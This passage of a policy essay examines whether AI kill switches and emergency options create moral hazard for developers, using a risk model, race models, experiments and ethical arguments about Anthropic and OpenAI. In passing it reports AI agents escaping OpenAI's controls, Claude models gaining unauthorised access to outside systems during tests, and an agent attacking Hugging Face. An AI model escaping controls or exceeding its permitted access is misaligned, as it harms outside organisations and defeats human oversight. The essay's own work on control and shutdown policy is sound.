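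The argument about timing has become much stronger since then. Agents have broken out of OpenAI's controls more than once in 2026, and a government that plans to start preparing in thirty years will be too late for this technology. But rapid progress also makes some preparations less valuable. Schelling warned that early work on geoengineering might be obsolete by the time anyone needed it, and his warning applies to AI over a much shorter period. A limit on computing power becomes less effective every year as training methods improve, and a shutdown procedure written for today's data centres may not suit the next generation of agents. Short timelines are therefore a stronger argument for preparations that are quick to make and easy to update than for a system that takes five years to build and assumes AI will still work as it does now.

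The reason about downsides is harder to apply here. The discussion was about AI safety research, much of which aims at prevention, whereas an emergency option is a backup plan, like sulphur injection. The worry about weakening the main plan therefore applies more directly to a kill switch than to research on making models safe. People now raise this worry, too. Even a supporter of the House kill-switch bill expects developers to release products faster once they can shut them down. The case for starting now is strong for cheap, general preparations, but for more ambitious ones it depends on whether a backup would make developers less careful.

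## Does having an emergency option lead developers to take more risk?

In theory, having an emergency option can lead developers to take more risk, and if they trust it too much, everyone can end up in more danger than without it. Nobody has measured whether this happens at AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from volunteers who played a game about an AI race, and from others who decided how many carbon offsets to buy after reading about stratospheric aerosol injection. A simple economic model helps interpret this evidence by showing which facts about a developer determine whether an emergency option increases the overall danger.

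### Why safety work can backfire

If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines did, hardly anybody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Early safety improvements made flying worth the risk, so they led to crashes that would not otherwise have happened.

A model published in 2024 applies this reasoning to a company that builds AI. The company chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. *S* is the amount of safety work that people have already done. *k* is the value that the company's leaders place on life without advanced AI, on a scale where an AI catastrophe is worth zero. (*C*, and later *q*, have different meanings here from those in the earlier formulas.)

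The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. This chance is 1 when *C* is zero and falls as *C* grows, but it falls more slowly when there is more safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the company gets *C* + *k*. Its expected payoff is therefore

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

Raising *C* a little brings a larger benefit if all goes well but makes that outcome less likely. Per unit of *C*, the gain is exp(−*C*/*S*) and the loss is exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)/*S*. The company does best where the two are equal, which is where (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 1, or

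*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is smaller than *k*, AI is so dangerous that the company does best to choose *C* = 0 and stay out.

Now let *k* be 1 and *S* be 2. The company chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. Then safety researchers double *S* to 4. If the company kept *C* at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 0.78. But its best choice is now *C* = 3, which lowers the chance of survival to 0.47. The company's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, while people who share the danger but get little of the benefit are worse off.

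This result depends on the company having room to raise *C*. Suppose technology or money limited *C* to 0.8. The company would already be at that limit when *S* was 2, with a 0.67 chance of survival. Doubling *S* would raise that chance to 0.82 because the company couldn't respond by raising *C* further.

### Are AI companies holding anything back?

The model's author thought in 2024 that fear of catastrophe was not restraining AI companies much, but that this could well change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. A commenter doubted that it would ever change, and pointed out that if companies go at full speed until they succeed or cause a disaster, they have no restraint to relax, so safety work simply helps.

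By 2026 Anthropic had shown some restraint, though people disagreed about how much. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Amodei listed measures that had cost Anthropic commercially, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's counterexamples included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and the fact that Anthropic's Claude now led 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for companies to slow down.

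Both lists can be accurate. Together they suggest that Anthropic restricts who may use its models, and for what, more than it limits how fast it improves them. Its six-week training delay, which gains two or three days by Lifland's estimate, fits this pattern. A better off switch could therefore loosen decisions about release the most. A company might release an agent to customers a few months earlier, or give it access to more of their systems, because it could always turn the agent off.

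At OpenAI the connection is more direct, because its August pause came partly from its Preparedness Framework. Under such a rule, the company holds back because a safeguard is missing and resumes once it exists. The safeguard is meant to let more dangerous work go ahead. That may be reasonable, but it makes risk compensation company policy. The rule also means the restraint the commenter doubted now exists at least some of the time.

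### Adding a switch

The 2024 model includes safety work, which makes accidents less likely, but not a kill switch, which would limit the damage once an accident has begun. The version below adds a kill switch. This extension is new, and no published source supports it.

Suppose that when things go wrong, a switch stops the AI in time with probability *q*. The world then goes back to life without advanced AI, which is worth *k*. If the switch fails, the catastrophe happens and the payoff is zero. Writing *P* for exp(−*C*/*S*), the company's expected payoff is

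*P*(*C* + *k*) + (1 − *P*)*qk* = *P*(*C* + *k*(1 − *q*)) + *qk*.

The company can't affect the final *qk*. The rest is the original problem with *k*(1 − *q*) in place of *k*, so the best choice becomes

*C* = *S* − *k*(1 − *q*).

For a company that was already going ahead, the switch raises *C* by *qk*. The company then has less to lose from an accident, so it takes more risk.

With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, a switch that works half the time leads the company to raise *C* from 1 to 1.5. The probability of an accident rises from 0.39 to 0.53, but the switch stops half of accidents, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 0.39 to 0.26. If the company had kept *C* at 1, the risk would have fallen to 0.20, so raising *C* cancels about a third of the switch's benefit.

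A company facing a more dangerous technology, with *S* = 1, would stay out altogether without the switch. If it has the same switch, it goes ahead with *C* = 0.5, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 0.20.

| How often the switch works | Accident (*S* = 2) | Catastrophe (*S* = 2) | Accident (*S* = 1) | Catastrophe (*S* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or no switch | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
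| 25% | 46% | 35% | 22% | 17% |
| 50% | 53% | 26% | 39% | 20% |
| 75% | 58% | 15% | 53% | 13% |
| 90% | 61% | 6% | 59% | 6% |
| Always | 63% | 0% | 63% | 0% |

For the company that would otherwise have stayed out, the most dangerous switch is one that works a little under half the time. It is reliable enough to persuade the company to go ahead, but it fails more often than it works. A useless switch wouldn't change the company's decision, and a perfect one would always prevent the catastrophe. A mediocre switch can also increase the danger when a company already takes a modest risk. With *S* = 1.5, a switch that works a quarter of the time raises the chance of catastrophe from 28 to 30 percent, while one that works half the time lowers it to 24 percent.

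The response also depends on *k*. Leaders who see little value in a world without advanced AI gain little from a switch that would return them to it, so having one hardly changes their behaviour. They were already taking about as much risk as the state of safety work made worthwhile. In this model, moral hazard is therefore mainly a problem with cautious companies. If a reckless company is forced to have a switch, extra risk-taking offsets very little of the benefit.

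Developers also have less reason to take extra risk if a shutdown would do a lot of damage. If a successful stop leaves the company with something worth only *b*, less than *k*, then *C* rises by *qb* instead of *qk*. A company that expects a shutdown to ruin it will stay almost as careful as before. Fallback systems therefore involve a trade-off, because they would make a shutdown easier to bear but would also give developers more reason to take risks.

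The formula doesn't carry over directly to the other emergency options. A pause that a government is sure to impose caps *C*, and a company can't respond by exceeding the cap. The more likely problem is crowding out, in which managers who expect a regulator to step in before things get dangerous may stop asking whether they should slow down. A conditional commitment caps *C* only if people expect the company to keep it.

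### Believing in a switch that doesn't work

Now suppose the company can be wrong about how well its switch works. A company with *S* = 2 and *k* = 1 that believes its switch will work 90 percent of the time chooses *C* = 1.9, and the chance of an accident rises to 61 percent. If the switch really is that reliable, the risk of catastrophe is only 6 percent. If it works half the time, the risk is 31 percent, still lower than the 39 percent without a switch. If it works less than about 36 percent of the time, the company would have been safer without one.

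The company can overrate its switch by more than fifty percentage points before the switch does net harm, which is a fairly wide margin. The company with *S* = 1 has no margin, because its risk was zero until the switch led it to enter. Underrating a switch makes everyone safer. If a company thinks its switch is useless but the switch works half the time, the company stays at *C* = 1 and the risk falls to 20 percent.

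Outsiders cannot easily tell how far real companies overrate their protection, but Anthropic has at least published its own assessment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it came from misalignment that the company knew about or that appeared only in some contexts. For hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, it judged mitigation only "somewhat likely", which sounds well short of 90 percent.

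In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In the terms of the model, they credited a low *C* rather than a high *S* or a good switch, and Anthropic is working to raise *C*. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

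So METR found a gap between apparent and actual protection, but it can't be compared with the 36 percent threshold. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which was enough to find weaknesses in an argument but not to measure how often a safeguard would work. Monitoring is also only one part of a shutdown, though a company can't use a shutdown switch in response to an accident it hasn't noticed.

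A second review, for which Anthropic provided much more internal data, raises a similar doubt about triggers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A company that waits for a warning before taking more care may carry on as usual after the warning should have come.

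Some of Anthropic's errors are easier to establish because the company found them itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were meant to be offline simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. According to a blogger's reading of the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that it had not noticed earlier.

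These failures involved isolation and filtering, not an emergency switch. Companies use isolation and filters every day, yet the January incident and the filter gap went unnoticed for months. They rarely use an emergency switch, so they have fewer chances to learn that it is broken. OpenAI, for example, discovered the fault in its automatic shutdown on the day the company needed to use it.

### When rivals are racing

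A company with competitors has another reason to continue development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, while the first to reach the more advanced AI has the best chance of winning a commercial prize.

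In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Racing is riskier because the laboratories compete for the prize and because each bears only a share of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the competition from the model first eliminates more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, competition explains 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in a milder scenario where racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk.

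The 18 months and the 75 percent are illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, not forecasts. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model can't show that companies are racing for the prize, because it is built on that assumption. It does show that if they are, one company's caution achieves little, because when a single laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

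The model also shows that safety measures only partly reduce the risk of a race if nothing limits its speed. If every laboratory had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord doesn't address how fast they develop AI, so in the model each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. An agreement to install kill switches would also leave that incentive in place.

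Gan's model doesn't include a switch, so any conclusion about moral hazard is an inference. If the prize determines how fast companies go and fear of disaster hardly matters, then a switch that reduces the fear won't make them go much faster, and it will still provide most of its protection. But fear may matter more. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing forever when the risk of disaster is low but cannot do so when it is high. A switch that made disaster look unlikely could start a race between firms that would otherwise have held back.

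The switch extension gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. Suppose two companies each choose their own *C* and their dangers add up. Each still picks *S* − *k*(1 − *q*), because the rival's danger reduces everything that depends on the company's own choice by the same proportion. With *S* = 1, *k* = 1 and a switch that works half the time, two companies that would have stayed out without the switch both go ahead. The risk of catastrophe is then 32 percent, compared with 20 percent for one company. With *S* = 2, the switch lowers the risk from 63 to 39 percent. These figures leave out the prize, which would push both companies to choose a higher *C*.

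### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simple version of this situation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it, so the average race took nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split the prize.

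After the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was a set maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, someone who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance.

The main planned comparison was between groups whose maximum risk of losing everything was 60 or 90 percent. Lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 percent has the same effect on a player as a backup that rescues a third of those who would otherwise lose everything. If both players chose Unsafe throughout a nine-round race, each could expect about 27 units with the lower maximum and about 7 with the higher one. Yet players chose Unsafe almost equally often in both groups. Their general appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, did not predict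 their choices either.

Players' choices were associated with their opponent's previous move. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, but this result was less robust. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as proof that one player's move caused the other's.

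The comparison between 60 and 90 percent seems to be evidence against risk compensation, since a partial backup made no visible difference. But players chose Unsafe often at every level of risk, so many of them may have had little room to choose it more. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10 percent, equivalent to a backup that rescues eight in nine. Those players tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main regressions. A very good backup might therefore change behaviour where a mediocre one doesn't, but this experiment doesn't establish whether it would.

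If people do copy a rival's risky moves, a switch could also lead companies that don't have one to take more risk. Suppose one company builds a reliable switch and releases its next model two months early. Its competitors see only the early release, and they may move up their own releases without building a switch.

### Hearing about sulphur

Climate researchers have tested for moral hazard more directly, by telling some people about a backup and not others. Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave German internet users €10 each. They could spend any of it on carbon offsets and keep the rest. Each offset cost €1 and cancelled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about stratospheric aerosol injection and its risks, and another read extra material about future climate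 change, to separate the effect of learning about aerosol injection from the effect of reading a longer text.

People who had read about aerosols bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 in the basic group and 4.22 in the group with the longer text. These differences were not statistically significant, but after adjusting for education, attitudes to climate change and other factors, Merk et al. found that the aerosol group bought about 0.8 more offsets than the basic group. If the idea of a backup had made people complacent, the aerosol group should have bought fewer. Even people who thought aerosols would work, and so had the most reason to cut back, did not do so.

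The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence against a decrease. Merk et al. removed 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, most of them for finishing in under twelve minutes. They had good reason to think these people had not read the text carefully, but dropping participants after random assignment can leave the groups unbalanced. The increase was also clear only after the statistical adjustment.

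Other studies support the same conclusion. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (Bodansky and Parker, 2021) describes a Yale experiment in Britain and the United States, where people who had read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change than people who had read about regulating pollution. It also reports similar results from Germany and Sweden. In some earlier surveys, the public seemed to accept the moral hazard argument, but Wagner and Merk cite work suggesting that this may partly reflect people's tendency to agree with any statement in a survey. They compare geoengineering to a first prescription for statins, which might give a patient an excuse to skip exercise or frighten the patient into starting.

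Sulphur aerosols seem to be a frightening emergency option. In the German experiment, 42 percent of those who read about them said they were more alarmed about climate change afterwards, and only 3 percent said they were less alarmed. Merk et al. think people bought more offsets mainly because they wanted to avoid a world that would need aerosols. A kill switch is unlikely to have that effect, because turning off a dangerous machine sounds sensible rather than desperate. In the switch extension, too, people are less tempted to rely on a backup that leaves them worse off. The climate experiments may therefore underestimate the moral hazard of a kill switch, although they could be a better guide to something like Vermeer's electromagnetic pulse.

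### Does research expose bad backups?

Bodansky and Parker go further and argue that research reduces moral hazard. Their main example is ocean iron fertilisation, which would feed iron to algae so that they absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the deep sea when they die. In 1988 it looked like a complete, if risky, answer to global warming, and critics warned that field tests would create moral hazard. More than a dozen tests then cast doubt on whether it worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers lost interest. According to a study that Bodansky and Parker cite, fewer than 10 percent of experts who favour a mixture of carbon-removal methods would include it. Bodansky and Parker suggest that without the tests, governments might have tried it on a large scale in a crisis.

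This matches what the model implies about mistaken beliefs. If a test reveals that a switch is bad, the company stops relying on it and becomes more careful. But by the same reasoning, a test that shows a backup works gives people a sound reason to take more risk. Bodansky and Parker accept that aerosol research might turn out well for aerosols, which would keep the option open. The iron example shows that research can remove false confidence in a backup, but it doesn't show how people behave when their confidence is justified.

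Their other example is Britain. In 2009 the Royal Society recommended spending £100 million on research into climate intervention, and the government later funded three projects on reflecting sunlight. Those projects ended in 2014 and nobody renewed them. British carbon emissions fell by more than 30 percent between 2009 and 2021, and in 2019 the country adopted a legally binding target of net zero. The example is useful evidence that research need not weaken emission cuts. But nobody knows what Britain would have done without the research, as Bodansky and Parker acknowledge, and three small projects were hardly a backup that a minister could rely on.

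Lin reaches the opposite conclusion. Lin expects direct evidence to be scarce, so he draws on psychology and on studies of insurance and safety equipment, and worries that people will mistake geoengineering for a comprehensive insurance policy. He also recalls that policymakers once avoided discussing adaptation, such as flood defences, for fear that it would distract from cutting emissions, but later accepted it as an essential part of climate policy. If attitudes to geoengineering change in the same way, the alarm people show in experiments today could fade as they get used to the idea. A half-hour experiment can't test for that, and Bodansky and Parker concede that familiarity might breed indifference.

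### From volunteers to companies

The people in these studies differ from AI companies in ways that matter for this question. The German participants were deciding about a few euros and could not affect whether anyone would ever spray sulphur. Merk et al. say that one cannot infer from their results how policymakers or interest groups would react. The players in the race game knew their exact risk and bore all of it. An AI company has to estimate its risk, often from tests it designed, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Taking more risk because others would bear the harm is moral hazard in the strict sense, which the race game was not designed to detect.

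None of these studies gave anyone a switch to control, either, so they can't show how much faster a company would move once it had one, or how much it would overrate the switch. They also can't distinguish companies that would have gone ahead without a switch from those that would have stayed out. For the first group, even a mediocre switch may be an improvement.

Evidence about companies would have to come from their own decisions. Even if Congress passed the House kill-switch bill, there would be too few frontier developers for a convincing comparison between companies just above its $500 million revenue threshold and those just below it. Researchers would probably learn more from the documents in which companies justify releasing a model. If a company's case for release depends on its ability to shut the model down, the switch has affected the decision, and a reader can check whether anyone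 tested the switch first.

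## Is preparing for an AI emergency a way of avoiding responsibility now?

Gardiner's moral corruption objection is about the reasons people give themselves for relying on a backup, whereas moral hazard is about what they do once they have one. The objection could apply even if a kill switch never led any company to take extra risks, because a company might use the switch only to feel or look responsible.

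Gardiner begins his paper with Benjamin Franklin's remark that it is convenient to be a "reasonable Creature", since one can find a reason for anything one wants to do. Franklin was describing how he broke a vegetarian diet that excluded fish. On a voyage from Boston, he smelled cod frying, remembered seeing smaller fish in the cods' stomachs, and decided that if fish ate one another, he could eat them.

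### The perfect moral storm

Gardiner calls climate change a "perfect moral storm" because it combines global, intergenerational and theoretical obstacles to behaving well.

The global obstacle is that each country's emissions spread over the whole world. Each country gets all the benefit of burning its own fuel and suffers only part of the damage, so it does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. The rich countries that emitted most are also more powerful and less vulnerable to the early effects, so the poor countries that suffer most cannot easily hold them to account.

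The intergenerational obstacle arises because the damage from emissions is delayed. By Gardiner's figures, 10 to 15 percent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for ten thousand years, so much of the damage falls on people who are not yet born and cannot complain. Each generation can benefit from burning fossil fuels and leave the damage to the next, which Gardiner calls "intergenerational buck-passing".

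The theoretical obstacle is that nobody has a convincing account of how to act under scientific uncertainty, what countries owe one another, or what we owe future generations. So anyone who wants to delay can find a respectable theory to justify it, and experts can't quickly show that the theory is wrong.

Wealthy people have a motive to accept weak arguments, and weak arguments are hard to recognise. This leads to moral corruption, which needn't involve lying, because the people who distort the argument usually convince themselves first. Gardiner thinks the arm-the-future argument is suspiciously convenient for the present generation, since paying for some research is much cheaper than cutting emissions. He is also wary of emergency arguments in general, because people, including despots, often declare an emergency to exempt themselves from the usual moral rules.

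### How much suspicion?

None of this shows that the arm-the-future argument is wrong. Franklin's reasoning about the cod was no better or worse for having occurred to him beside a frying pan. But that setting is relevant when other people decide how much weight to give his conviction.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between a disinterested judge and one who stands to profit. Suppose half of all arguments of some kind are sound. The disinterested judge accepts 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones, so this judge's approval raises the chance that an argument is sound from 50 to 82 percent. The judge who stands to profit also accepts 90 percent of the sound arguments, but accepts 80 percent of the unsound ones, so that judge's approval raises the chance only to 53 percent.

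When a judge stands to gain from an argument, the judge's approval is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the argument any less likely to be sound. Gardiner's objection is likewise a reason to ignore the enthusiasm of people who would benefit and to have someone else check the reasoning.

### What the person who causes a crisis owes

Gardiner's point about "additional liabilities" is a stronger objection to the argument, because it would apply even if everyone had good motives. The argument concludes that "we" should choose geoengineering if "we" are forced to, but the people who fail to cut emissions now are mostly not the people who may have to spray sulphur later. The word "we" makes the present generation look like a helpful adviser to its descendants, when it is causing the problem they would face.

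Gardiner argues that someone who puts others in a terrible position through a moral failure owes them more than a bad way out. The wrongdoer should help them find better options and compensate them if those options are burdensome. In the climate case, the present generation might owe its descendants a large compensation fund or a worldwide programme for refugees. It might even have to try risky geoengineering on itself to spare them. People owe even more if they let the crisis develop for a modest gain, partly because they knew that others would have a lesser evil available. In that case, Gardiner thinks they also deserve punishment.

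The same reasoning can be applied to a kill switch. Suppose a developer could fix a dangerous flaw in an agent for $100 million, but spends $20 million on a switch instead. The agent then attacks some hospitals, which lose $500 million rather than the $2 billion the attack would have cost them without the switch. The switch was worth buying, but by choosing it over the repair the developer saved $80 million and left the hospitals $500 million worse off. On Gardiner's view, the developer owes them that $500 million, and more if it skipped the repair because it knew the switch was there.

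Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a related point about AI companies in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares is unsure whether people may build a technology that threatens everyone because they would do it more safely than their competitors, but argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Soares is writing about building AI rather than preparing for emergencies, so the link to additional liabilities is an inference. Still, it suggests that a developer should meet some of those liabilities before any crisis. It could start by supporting binding limits on its own work, or by telling the public plainly how large it thinks the danger is.

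### Does the storm reach AI?

The global part fits AI best. A company that speeds up keeps the extra profit while everyone shares the extra danger, as in Gan's model of racing laboratories. States competing for military advantage have a similar problem. People in countries without a frontier AI company bear the risk without any vote on it.

But climate negotiators have to satisfy nearly two hundred governments, whose citizens burn fuel in billions of engines and boilers, whereas only a few companies lead AI development. The heads of those companies can contact each other directly, so "the others won't stop" is a weaker excuse for them, although antitrust law gives them a reason to be careful about what they discuss.

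The intergenerational part of the argument fits AI badly, because some of the people building it think the harm could come within their own lifetimes. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. That month Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. People with these beliefs will also be around to answer for smaller disasters, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control.

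Developers can still impose risks on people alive today. If AI goes well, the founder of an AI company becomes enormously rich, while a farmer in Malawi may get better medicine. If it goes as badly as Hubinger fears it might, both die. They face the same risk of losing everything, but only the founder chose to take it. Coxon's resignation note, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". In a smaller emergency, the harm can fall on outsiders alone. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on its systems.

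Amodei would say that this understates what the farmer stands to gain. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delay also kills people. Building AI would then be more like operating on a patient without asking than like dumping waste in a river, but even a skilled surgeon whose patient recovers should have asked first.

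The theoretical part fits AI at least as well as it fits the climate. People don't agree on how likely extinction is, or on how to decide what to do if the chance is 10 percent. According to Soares, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in an interview whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". A developer can choose from a wide range of estimates, and some of them will always allow it to continue.

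It can be very difficult to tell a good argument from a convenient one. Amodei has taken two positions on slowing AI down, and both were convenient at the time, though both may have been correct. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is plausible, but it also suited a company that wanted to keep building. By September 2026 he had concluded that a slowdown would be useful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that by then Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and a slowdown tends to suit whoever is in front.

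### The landlord, the council and the tenants

The objection also depends on who proposes the emergency option. Suppose a block of flats has a faulty boiler that may leak carbon monoxide. The landlord could replace the boiler but fits alarms instead. The council could order the landlord to replace it but hands out alarms. The tenants' association buys alarms while it campaigns for a new boiler. The alarms work equally well in all three cases, but the landlord, the council and the tenants are left with different duties.

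The objection is strongest against an AI developer, which is in the landlord's position. When a developer makes the arm-the-future argument, its forecast that AI development will stay unsafe is partly a forecast of its own conduct, which it could change. The developer can reply, often correctly, that it is predicting its rivals' failures and not its own, but every rival can give the same reply.

Gardiner also doubts people who say that no better policy is politically possible. He asks why modest research on a backup would do any better if politics is that hopeless. The claim is weaker when it comes from someone who helps to make the better policy impossible. Soares reports that AI leaders say they can't stop the train. People with no control over AI development can fairly say that, but it sounds odd coming from those who help to drive it, even if they share control with others.

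Governments differ in how much they can do to prevent an AI emergency. The US government doesn't build the leading commercial models, but it wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, and it could make the American companies develop AI more carefully. A kill-switch law would upset those companies much less than a limit on development, so Congress might be tempted to pass one and consider the matter settled. Kenya's government can do hardly anything about how a company in San Francisco trains its models, so if it prepares to disconnect a dangerous system, it has no failure of its own to excuse. It resembles the future generation in Gardiner's argument, which has to cope with an emergency that other people made.

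A campaigner who wants development stopped is like the tenants' association. MIRI's researchers earn nothing from frontier AI and want the Off Switch so that governments can halt development. They are asking for prevention, so they can hardly be using the Off Switch to avoid it. But campaigners have their own temptations, because alarming forecasts attract donors and attention. Gardiner's warning about people who claim emergencies to escape the usual rules also applies to any treaty that would allow military strikes on data centres. The powers campaigners request deserve more suspicion than their reasons for preparing.

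### Anthropic's case for building

Anthropic is one of the companies building AI, but it claims that its involvement makes AI development safer. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI. Several organisations can build it, so a careful one can reduce the total danger by showing the others what is possible. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

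The reasoning can be set out as a lesser-evil argument:

1. It would be best if everybody developed AI slowly enough to make it safe.
2. Other companies and countries will develop it quickly whatever Anthropic does.
3. A frontier that includes a careful company is less dangerous than one without.
4. So careful people should build frontier AI.

This is a reconstruction, and Amodei would not call building AI an evil, because he expects so much good from it. In September he described Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" between building recklessly fast and leaving AI to authoritarian powers. But the argument has to justify more than the one Gardiner criticized, because Crutzen proposed only research, while Anthropic is already building the technology it warns about.

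There is good evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, graded nine AI developers in 2026 and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic scored 2.66, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 0.7 and failed. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, so the institute has no obvious reason to flatter the company. But the third step requires Anthropic's presence to make the whole frontier safer, which is more than being safer than its rivals. Amodei admits to a "real tension" here. Leading the race gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the field.

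An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that tension. Suppose that without Anthropic, the other companies would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's example makes them a quarter less dangerous, which lowers the figure to 15 percent. Its own models add 3 percentage points, for a total of 18, so the world is safer with Anthropic. Now suppose that competition from Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry, which raises the danger from them by a fifth. Their share rises from 15 to 18 and the total to 21, so the world would be safer without Anthropic. The break-even point is an increase of about 13 percent. Nobody can measure the effect nearly that precisely, and people who work at Anthropic have a strong incentive to underestimate it, even if they are honest.

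Zarkesh (2026) describes something like this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about two years later, partly from doubt that the world was better off because the company existed. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but sees a problem in the belief that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors. That belief makes keeping the company ahead look like altruism, so compromises on safety that keep it there become easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable.

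If Zarkesh is right, this is very close to what Gardiner means by moral corruption. Each change had a moral reason, and each let the company do something that was also good for business. But this is one person's account, and a company could have made the same changes honestly as its rivals caught up and the technology proved more useful.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The next day, Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion, the most in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

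Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Hendrycks doesn't use Gardiner's term, but he makes the same accusation, which is more about self-deception than lying.

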